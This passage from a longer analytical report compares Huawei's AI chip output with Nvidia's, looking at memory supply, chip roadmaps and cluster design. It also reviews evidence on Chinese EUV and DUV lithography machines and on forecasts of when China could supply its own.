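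Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Its chips deliver slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's in 2026, so the gap in bandwidth is about the same as the gap in HBM. Nvidia's output on this measure is 71 times Huawei's in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. Bandwidth is often the better measure for a company that mostly generates answers for users, because reading memory takes more time than arithmetic.

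### More memory by 2030, or by smuggling

Epoch AI also works through an optimistic case for 2030. It assumes that China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month, well above an estimate of 1.4 million that it cites, and devote 30 per cent of them to HBM, which would be 18 times their HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

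For this calculation, Epoch AI had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980, the chip Huawei plans for 2029. It assumed 384 gigabytes of memory and 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. In September Huawei gave preliminary figures of 384 gigabytes and 28,000 trillion. The chip's 8-bit speed, on which H100-equivalents depend, is 7,200 trillion. Epoch AI's assumption would have implied 8,000 trillion, because Ascend chips had until now done half as many 8-bit operations as 4-bit ones. The optimistic case therefore gets slightly worse on the 8-bit measure but 75 per cent better for inference with 4-bit numbers.

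Smuggling could add more in the short run. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this implausible, because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at a very low price. Smaller amounts do reach China. CNews cites a Reuters source who says Chinese companies have been getting advanced HBM through the grey market since the controls tightened in December 2024.

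### Why the 950PR does without HBM

The 950PR can use slower memory because Huawei designed it for prefill, the first of the two stages of inference. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in the second stage, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. The chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory in both stages, but in prefill it can use each one for every token of the prompt before fetching the next.

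The 950PR can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 1.6 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it must do 625 operations per byte to run at full speed. In a simple model with 8-bit parameters, each byte supports two operations per token, so a prompt of a little over 300 tokens, about a page of text, is enough. In decode, each user contributes only one token at a time, so the chip would need to serve more than 300 users at once, and it would also have to read each user's stored conversation. The 950DT has the same logic dies but reads 4 trillion bytes a second, so it would need only 125 users.

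*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by a senior Huawei executive, calls the 950PR's memory a "low-cost HBM" of Huawei's own design. But Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, partly because CXMT was already making LPDDR in quantity when production began. The memory's bandwidth is half that of the 910C's HBM, which fits either description. Either way, Huawei could make hundreds of thousands of these chips at a time when CXMT made hardly any HBM.

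Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and H200, while Epoch AI puts it at half the H100's speed. The choice of number format probably explains the difference. The 950PR does about as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit operations, so switching to 4-bit numbers doesn't make it any faster.

### Earlier forecasts and what followed

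In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued that memory would soon limit Huawei's production more than logic dies would. Using their model, they estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, far above a reported figure of 200,000. Much of that output depended on a stockpile of more than 2.9 million logic dies that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of the controls. They expected the stockpile to run out by mid-2026.

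By then SMIC would be able to take over. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7 nm and denser chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They say that 20,000 wafers a month would make millions of Ascend dies a month. That is too high, because only about 80 of the 910C's large dies fit on a wafer, so even a perfect yield would give 1.6 million. The error doesn't affect their main point, which is that the supply of HBM limits production. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

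They also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked in trade talks for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

Patel and colleagues concluded that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and under a million in any case. If Epoch AI and the *Wall Street Journal* are right, Huawei is making nearly twice as many as in 2025. The forecast was more accurate for chips with HBM, of which Epoch AI counts 750,000. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory, an alternative to HBM, as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei's own reported plan for 2026 was also lower than its apparent output, at up to 1.6 million dies including stock, or about 800,000 chips at two dies each, according to the IEEE Communications Society.

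Forecasts of Chinese HBM have erred in the other direction. In 2025 CXMT was testing HBM3, the generation used in the original H100, and planned to launch it in 2026. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT could probably make the faster HBM3E in 2026 too. By late November Downing reported that HBM3E was in risk production, which means a factory is making chips before it has proved the process. So CXMT may have reached HBM3E on time, but not in volume.

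Prices suggest that memory is still the bottleneck. Chinese AI chips became 20 to 50 per cent more expensive in the two months before a September CNews report, and Reuters' sources blamed the cost of memory. Huawei's list price for a 950DT card rose to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and about the same bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, and with the B300 still at $40,000, the B300 offers about six times as much arithmetic per dollar and twice as much bandwidth.

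### Huawei's September schedule

On 17 September 2026, Huawei moved up the schedule for its next chips. Its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) schedules the Ascend 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists the specifications. The last column shows 8-bit speed divided by memory.

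| Chip | Due | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Speed per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 192 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 288 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7,200 | 384 | 38.4 | 18.8 |

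The new dates narrow the gap between individual Nvidia and Huawei chips. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's newest chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's on 4-bit numbers, because the 950 would still have been Huawei's best for most of the year. The same Nvidia chip is about nine times as fast as the 960DT. Xu had promised that the 970 would perform 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 8,000 trillion 4-bit ones. The chip will now perform 3,600 trillion and 14,000 trillion, which suits inference better than training.

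An earlier launch won't necessarily give China more compute. If HBM is the limit, total compute depends on how much arithmetic Huawei gets from each gigabyte. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would ship a version of the 950DT with only 96 gigabytes, which gives 10.4 trillion operations per gigabyte, compared with 6.9 trillion for the 960DT. Putting the same supply of HBM into the newer chip would therefore produce a third less compute, though in fewer and faster chips. The 960PR is more useful if HBM is scarce. Its bandwidth is a quarter of the 960DT's, which suggests that Huawei will keep using cheaper memory for prefill. Epoch AI had seen no sign of this in the earlier roadmap.

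Huawei also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet domestic demand. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) calls the admission candid and cautions that some of the announced numbers have yet to be confirmed in a datasheet.

### What large clusters make up for

Huawei connects many more chips into each system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them much like one machine, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. IEEE ComSoc reports that Xu acknowledged that a single Ascend can't match an Nvidia chip and presented larger clusters as the answer.

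| System | Chips | Link per chip, each way (TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 | Shown with 1,024 |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | Up to 4,096 | 1.1 | Announced |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | Up to 15,488 | 1.1 | Planned for late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 | In use |
| Nvidia NVL72, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 | Due in late 2026 |

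Huawei's own figures imply that it would take 17 Ascends to match the computing power of one Nvidia chip. Xu said that a full Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's next system and 6.7 times its computing power. But Nvidia was then counting each of its two-die chips as two processors, so the Atlas would have 114 times as many whole chips.

The link speeds aren't directly comparable either. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei managed this with 384 chips, at a lower speed, but Epoch AI explains that it can't do so with thousands. The Atlas 950 joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in a full system. Its link speed of 1 terabyte a second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested,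 and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to work out how congested they get.

This layout suits some work well, such as running a mixture-of-experts model, whose experts can be spread over many chips so that each chip holds fewer of them and the messages between chips are small. Work that needs constant exchange between distant chips would run poorly. Nvidia's systems face a similar drop, since data leaving a rack travels at a ninth of the speed it does inside, but their stronger chips allow more of the heavy traffic to stay within the rack.

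The only Atlas 950 that Huawei has shown in public, in July 2026, had 1,024 accelerator cards, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be a single group, without the top layer of shared links, based on Epoch AI's description. Huawei says that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use but doesn't say how large the installed systems are. It also says that customers have installed more than 1,000 of the older 384-chip systems, up from 300 a year earlier. If full, 1,000 of those systems would hold about 384,000 910Cs, roughly a third of the number Huawei will have made in 2025 and 2026, according to combined estimates from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI.

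Larger systems also use more power. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix 384 uses nearly four times as much as comparable Nvidia systems. Copper cables reach only two cabinets, so Huawei connects the rest with optical links, and the parts that convert signals to light and back also use power. In the Atlas 960E, Huawei replaces 48,000 of these parts with 5,500 larger units and says this saves over 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the system's 4,096 chips.

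Failures also become more frequent as systems grow. If each chip failed once in five years, a rack of 72 would lose one about every 25 days, and a system of 8,192 would lose one about every five hours. Cables and optical parts also fail. Xu claimed that Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable, partly by switching to a spare path within 100 billionths of a second of a fault. Huawei claims 99.8 per cent availability for the Atlas 960E, which would mean about an hour and a half of downtime a month. No outside tests support either claim.

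Large clusters can raise utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. In a simulation by Huawei, a cluster of 100,000 chips built from 4,096-chip systems had 2.75 times the utilisation of one built from eight-chip servers. But Nvidia's customers can buy 72-chip racks, so eight-chip servers are a weak comparison. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is better evidence, because about 50,000 Chinese chips worked well enough together to train it, though each did far less useful work than an H800. Clusters let a Chinese developer run a very large job, but they use up the national supply of chips quickly. All 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill 39 Atlas 950s.

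### Whether the models underrate China

Chinese logic capacity is growing fast. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools for its own factories, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2025, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, relayed forecasts that the combined capacity of Huawei's new factories would surpass SMIC's output on comparable lines, and that SMIC would double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. It added that these forecasts assumed enough lithography machines and American equipment, and that some of the lines might be only pilot runs. Extra logic dies also need extra HBM to become HBM-based AI chips. Huawei could use the extra dies by building chips with less memory per unit of compute, but Epoch AI notes that SMIC's wafers could then become the bottleneck.

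Epoch AI's comparison leaves out Cambricon, MetaX, Biren, Alibaba and other Chinese designers. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its model that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of domestic AI compute, which would put the Chinese total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. But the comparison also leaves out Nvidia's foreign competitors. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM, and much of the rest goes into other companies' AI chips.

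Another common argument is that China has enough cheap electricity to run chips and clusters that use power inefficiently. This would make each Chinese chip more useful, especially an old one that would cost too much to run elsewhere, but it wouldn't increase the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies the main obstacles as the cost of making chips at scale and unreliable software.

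The best argument for a higher estimate is that CXMT could convert more of its factories from ordinary memory to HBM. Epoch AI's figures put HBM at less than 9 per cent of CXMT's wafers in 2026. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. If CXMT used half of its wafers for HBM at the same yield, Huawei would have almost six times as much Chinese HBM, and the 200-fold gap with Nvidia would shrink to about 34-fold.

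CXMT would need more tools for the vertical connections that run through each stack. Patel and colleagues say that in 2025 it had not built out the equipment to convert its ordinary lines. It could still buy leading tools for these connections from Japanese suppliers, but the MATCH Act would make that much harder. CXMT also has a commercial reason to wait, because ordinary memory is selling at very high prices and 2026 has been a record year for the company.

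## Reports on Chinese lithography machines

The factories covered by these production estimates print their finest layers on imported scanners. SMIC and CXMT could run those scanners for a while without ASML's help, but a lasting domestic chip supply would require Chinese scanners. Reports of such machines have been frequent since 2025, mostly from anonymous sources or the makers themselves.

### What a lithography machine has to do

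In an EUV machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into plasma, which gives off EUV light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30 per cent of the light that reaches them. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent remains (0.7¹⁰), so the source has to be very powerful.

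The mirrors project the pattern from a mask onto the wafer while the mask and wafer are both moving. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, ASML's newest EUV machine positions the wafer to within a nanometre and checks its position 20,000 times a second. Each layer also has to line up with the layers beneath it. Modern scanners have two wafer stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. According to ITHome, this raises output by about 35 per cent.

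A factory needs all of this at once, for months at a time. The number of good wafers a machine prints in a year is its hourly rate times the hours it runs times the share it prints correctly. A new machine that can print a perfect test wafer might still print far fewer good wafers in a year than ASML's. If it is half as fast, runs half as many hours and spoils a fifth of its wafers, it prints a fifth as many (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8).

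Coverage of Xizhi, an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou, confused precision with production speed. Officials claimed it could draw lines 8 nanometres wide, and Chinese media presented it as a way around ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the machine draws a pattern point by point, which makes it far too slow for high-volume production. It is useful for research and for making masks.

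A working EUV prototype can be many years away from commercial chips. ASML had one in 2001 and shipped sample machines to customers in 2006, but chipmakers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A team of former ASML engineers completed a Chinese EUV prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine was generating EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. The team made the prototype many times larger to get more power after failing to match the size of ASML's machines.

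Many of the machine's parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved.

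Optics are the prototype's main weakness. The project has struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Carl Zeiss makes for ASML, which take months to produce. An institute in Changchun made the machine operational by working out how to bring EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement.

The government wants the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Neither date is for high-volume production. A machine built from salvaged parts is also hard to copy in quantity, though engineers can learn a great deal from it.

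Reuters found public records that support parts of this account. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, now heads a team in Shanghai that filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. The Changchun institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. These records show that China is investing in EUV research, but only the anonymous sources say that the prototype works.

The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* compares the prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. The comparison may overrate the prototype, since ASML's customers could test those machines in their own research centres.

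Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment and relied on DUV for now, but he did not confirm the reported machine. Huawei published a summary on 6 October, and Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* (2026) notes that he gave no details of progress and no production date. 聯合新聞網's *華為余承東證實 大陸正研發EUV曝光機* adds that the DUV machines now in use are fully Chinese, but that claim isn't in Yu's quoted remarks, and SMIC's dependence on imported scanners contradicts it.

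### New sources of EUV light

Lin's team has published measurements of its EUV light source, which uses a solid-state laser. This is smaller and wastes less electricity than the carbon dioxide laser of more than 10 kilowatts in ASML's source. The important figure is conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable EUV light. UNN's *China achieves breakthrough in EUV field for chip manufacturing*, relaying an April 2025 South China Morning Post report, gives the team's best result as 3.42 per cent. A Dutch research centre had reached 3.2 per cent with the same kind of laser in 2019. Lin's team says its result is more than half that of commercial sources.

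The laser's power is the larger problem. Solid-state lasers have reached the kilowatt range. Converting 3.42 per cent of one kilowatt to extreme ultraviolet light would yield about 34 watts, before losses in the collecting mirrors.

In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by alumni of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a prototype EUV source at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but it didn't switch the source on at the fair. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that the company may have measured the power at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it at the intermediate focus, where the collected light enters the rest of the machine. Langdao's other specifications support this, because a 1,000-watt laser with a conversion efficiency of just over 2 per cent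 would give about 20 watts at the plasma.

| Source | Year | Power | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML demonstration machine | 2007 | about 10 W | Intermediate focus |
| Cymer, in early ASML machines | 2012 | up to 11 W | During wafer exposure |
| Cymer | 2013 | about 40 W | Intermediate focus |
| Gigaphoton (Japan), ten-minute test | 2014 | 118 W | Not stated |
| ASML, high-volume production | 2018 | 250 W | Not stated |
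| Langdao Silex | 2026 | over 15 W | Probably at the plasma |

The figure for ASML in 2018 comes from Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, and the others come from Tom's Hardware. Even if all of Langdao's 15 watts were usable, each exposure would take about 17 times as long as with a 250-watt source. Gigaphoton's test is also a reason for caution, because it produced far more power than Langdao claims, yet twelve years later ASML is still the only company selling EUV machines.

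Langdao's staff told 聯合新聞網 that even a low-power EUV source needs another three to five years to reach volume production, and that they wanted people to be patient (*陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*).

Another group, associated with Tsinghua, hopes to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and has reportedly received funding for a test site. The AI Futures Project regards this as early research. If the accelerator worked, it would replace the laser and tin used to produce the light, but a lithography machine would still need mirrors, stages and alignment.

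### Immersion DUV machines

China has made more progress with immersion DUV, the type of machine SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that aimed for mass production as early as 2027. Yuliangsheng's parent is SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of Huawei. The machine was in the 28 nm class, meaning it can print the features of a 28 nm chip in a single exposure.

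SMIC's test was stronger evidence than an announcement, because a chipmaker was trying the machine in its own factory. But there is little information about how many wafers SMIC printed or which layers it used the machine for.

On 27 July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed, state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion lithography machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML's shares fell more than 8 per cent that day. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in an article that The Straits Times carried as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*.

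The Information cited two people for the planned deliveries, while Reuters relied on one for the company's name. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations, so its machine has no public specifications. Corporate records show a company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital and two state-owned shareholders. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng. According to Reuters' source, it has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest maker of lithography machines. One of Aishengna's shareholders is Shanghai Electric, which is in the same group as SMEE. This evidence makes a merger of the country's immersion projects quite believable, but it doesn't show how well the machine works.

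Reports differ on how far the programme has progressed. The Information expected deliveries later in 2026. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five machines had already been delivered and were being tested in factories. Reuters' source said that the machine still needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. None of the three chipmakers has confirmed receiving one.

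"Mass production" overstates an output of five machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, calls it "limited commercial deployment". ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. If both companies meet their plans, Aishengna's output will be about 4 per cent of ASML's in 2026 and 12 per cent in 2027. Even that output would matter to China, because its factories can't freely buy ASML's best models.

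According to bin.ua, some of the machine's critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers are limiting production this year. Factories may then need many months to qualify each machine, that is, to prove that it prints reliably enough for chips they intend to sell.

A 28 nm-class machine may also not align its passes precisely enough to make 7 nm chips by multipatterning. ASML's NXT:1950i, released in 2009, could make 22 nm chips with two passes per layer. ASML took six more years to release the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. Both machines use the same kind of light, so ASML spent those years mostly on improving alignment and speed. The AI Futures Project puts Yuliangsheng's prototype at the level ASML had reached two years before the NXT:1950i.

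There are good reasons for scepticism. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* said that SMEE had been promising a 28 nm machine "in half a year" for about a decade, and called the July news mostly public relations. The expert thought Huawei's projects had gone better but were far more secret. SMEE's record is an uncertain guide to Aishengna, because Aishengna also has Yuliangsheng's engineers. Aishengna is probably not seeking publicity either, since it has no website.

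### SMEE's dry machines

In November 2026 SMEE exhibited a model of its newest lithography platform at an import fair in Shanghai. The platform comes in two versions, the SSC800, which uses 248-nanometre krypton fluoride (KrF) light for features of about 110 nanometres, and the SSB800, which uses 365-nanometre "i-line" light for features of about 280 nanometres. Both are dry machines, with no water under the lens. Neither can replace an immersion scanner or make the fine layers of an AI chip, but they could take over some of the coarser layers.

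In December 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology announced a contract to buy an SSC800/10 from SMEE. The SSC800 is a KrF machine, as TrendForce suspected at the time and the November exhibit confirms. The "800" in the name started rumours that SMEE had finally sold a 28 nm machine, but its 28 nm project is the SSA800. The contract is solid evidence that SMEE has a customer for the SSC800, but it is not evidence about immersion lithography.

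SMEE claims that more than 90 per cent of the key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports further claims that several machines have long been used in leading Chinese logic and memory factories, operate more than 92 per cent of the time, and have supported the output of over 10 million wafers. SMEE says that their image quality matches that of foreign rivals and that their alignment and speed are catching up.

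A dozen machines could expose about 10 million wafers in a year, if each handled an illustrative 100 wafers an hour and ran 92 per cent of the time. The total may also count every wafer made on a production line that includes an SMEE machine. Even so, a dozen reliable machines would be a real change for the company. SMEE earned about $50 million from its first KrF machine in the early 2010s before discontinuing it, and its 90 nm machine, a prototype in 2011, never achieved commercial sales. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". Two years later, another executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year at a customer's factory.

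SMEE doesn't name its customers, and none has confirmed the new figures. The claims are plausible for dry machines, which are much easier to build than immersion ones.

| Machine or component | Best evidence | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen EUV prototype | Two anonymous people with knowledge of the project | Power, image quality, any working chip |
| Lin Nan's EUV source | Published measurements and patents | Performance inside a lithography machine |
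| Langdao's EUV source | Company claims and an unlit exhibit | Usable power, hours of operation |
| Yuliangsheng's immersion machine | Press report of a test at SMIC | Scale of the test, alignment, yield |
| Aishengna's immersion machine | Three anonymous people across two reports, plus company records | Specifications, deliveries, use on chips for sale |
| SMEE's KrF machine | Government purchase contract and company claims | Customers, speed, hours of operation |

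According to CSIS, public claims deserve caution because Chinese companies, universities and local governments compete for Beijing's attention and money, and announcing a breakthrough helps them get both. The most serious programmes seem to publish the least, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence about their progress.

### Parts and materials

Langdao says that 90 per cent of its light source's components are Chinese, similar to SMEE's figure for its dry machines. But a machine can't run without the remaining components. Langdao's staff told 聯合新聞網 that the other 10 per cent of the light source's components are mainly key ones that trade restrictions keep out. They said Chinese companies can make these, but not yet as reliably.

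An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on some 5,100 suppliers. It has close ties to the most important ones. It bought Cymer, which makes light sources, in 2013, and it owns almost a quarter of Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes the optics and supplies EUV parts to nobody else. The German company Trumpf supplies the lasers. A Chinese builder must find domestic substitutes for all of these at the same time. Many of the candidates began as university or state research projects and have little experience of commercial production.

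Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, may be an even more awkward dependency. James (2026) reports in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 per cent of the market for the resist used in immersion machines. The AI Futures Project gives the same figure for KrF resist and says that Chinese work on EUV resist has barely begun. Resist usually deteriorates within months, so a factory can't stockpile enough to last many years. A factory with a fully Chinese scanner would still be exposed to a cut-off if it relied on Japanese resist.

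China does much better with other chipmaking machines. Soha cites a Bernstein estimate that domestic suppliers have 28 per cent of China's market for wafer-processing equipment in 2026, and a forecast that they will have 52 per cent in 2028. But lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, so Chinese suppliers could pass 50 per cent without selling any lithography machines.

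Nikkei Asia reported in 2025 that SMIC and CXMT had lost significant yield by using domestic equipment, but kept using it and shared production data to help toolmakers improve. They have replaced some foreign tools for metrology, the measurement and inspection of wafers. Replacing them is harder at advanced nodes, and the AI Futures Project warns that controls on foreign metrology, etching and deposition machines could leave China unable to test its own EUV machines properly. Engineers need to measure a defect accurately to tell whether the scanner or a later step caused it.

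Chipmaking also depends on software. Chip designers rely heavily on programs from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens of Germany. Factories also need computational lithography software, which alters the pattern on a mask to correct in advance for the way light will blur it. Multipatterning makes this harder because the software has to split one layer across several masks.

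### Keeping the ASML machines running

For the next few years, China's chip output will depend more on the roughly 340 DUV machines already in its factories than on new Chinese scanners. If Aishengna makes the 25 machines it plans by the end of 2027, they will equal about 7 per cent of that number, and each will probably do less work than an ASML machine.

The imported machines need replacement parts and engineers who know them. The MATCH Act's requirement of US permission for servicing could therefore do more damage than its ban on sales, though the damage would build up gradually as parts failed.

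Chinese companies have been preparing for a cut-off. In 2024 they bought €8.9 billion of equipment from ASML, 41 per cent of its system sales. Older ASML machines are also offered at auction, and Reuters found listings on a Chinese site as late as October 2025. Some buyers want foreign equipment only to study how it fits together. The graduates dismantling DUV components in the Shenzhen project may therefore help China sooner by learning to make spare parts for ASML's machines than by helping to build a new machine.

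## Forecasts of when indigenous supply will arrive

Published dates for China's independence in lithography run from 2028 to 2044. Much of that spread comes from forecasters having different events in mind. Between first light and independence, a country has to reach several milestones:

- A prototype produces the right light and perhaps prints a test pattern.
- Someone makes a first working chip with the machine.
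- Chipmakers use such machines in high-volume production. ASML's EUV machines took 18 years to get here from the first prototype.
- Toolmakers build enough machines to supply all the AI chips the country wants.
- Factories can run without foreign machines, parts or materials, which makes supply indigenous. The Netherlands would fail this test, because ASML buys its mirrors and lasers from German companies.
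- The country's chips match those of a leader that keeps improving.

These are easy to confuse. Reuters reported that the Chinese government wants its EUV prototype to produce working chips by 2028. Four months later, The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* described 2028 as the target for mass production. The same article quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, who thinks a high-volume EUV machine is unlikely "within the next decade". That period runs to 2036, six years past the end of the headline's "this decade".

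Survey questions are also ambiguous. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive photolithography industry. A competitive industry could mean one that makes good machines, makes many machines or matches ASML. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, and the AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might meet that description many years before high-volume production.

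The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from the public, asked more careful questions about whether a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines capable of at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026, and EUV machines capable of at least 90 before 1 January 2030. But a machine with many Japanese parts could meet either threshold. The researcher behind the questions defines indigenisation much more strictly, as domestic equipment that can meet all of China's advanced AI needs.

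### Adding ASML's history to China's

The AI Futures Project published the most explicit forecast in June 2026 with the publication The Substrate. It estimates when Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips will each be in large-scale commercial use.

The forecasters used two methods. In the first, they took the number of years the world's chip industry needed to get from an early step to the milestone, and added it to the year China took a similar step. In the second, they matched China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and added the number of years ASML then took to reach the milestone.

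| Milestone | Years it took elsewhere | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips on immersion DUV | 30, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2002, when SMEE began | 2032 |
| | 27, from ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to 2018 | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 2038 |
| | 8, from ASML's level in 2007 to its first scanner fit for 7 nm (2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2033 |
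| | 11, from ASML's level in 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 2036 |
| 5 nm chips on EUV | 23, from the first EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| | 23, as above | 2021, when Huawei turned to chipmaking tools | 2044 |
| | 12, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to 2020 | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2037 |
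| | 14, from ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2020 | 2025, the Shenzhen prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints for immersion DUV are 2035 by the first method and between 2034 and 2035 by the second. For EUV they are 2041 and 2038. The forecasters recommend starting from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, then adjusting for how China's case differs. They think any date in the 2020s needs strong justification.

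The ranges show how much the result changes when the forecasters choose different start and end dates. They don't indicate how likely any date is, and they are easy to misread. A headline on James's article about Aishengna, for example, presents the result of the last of four calculations as a deadline, with the first viable 7 nm-capable scanner ready "by 2038".

### How much one company's history can tell

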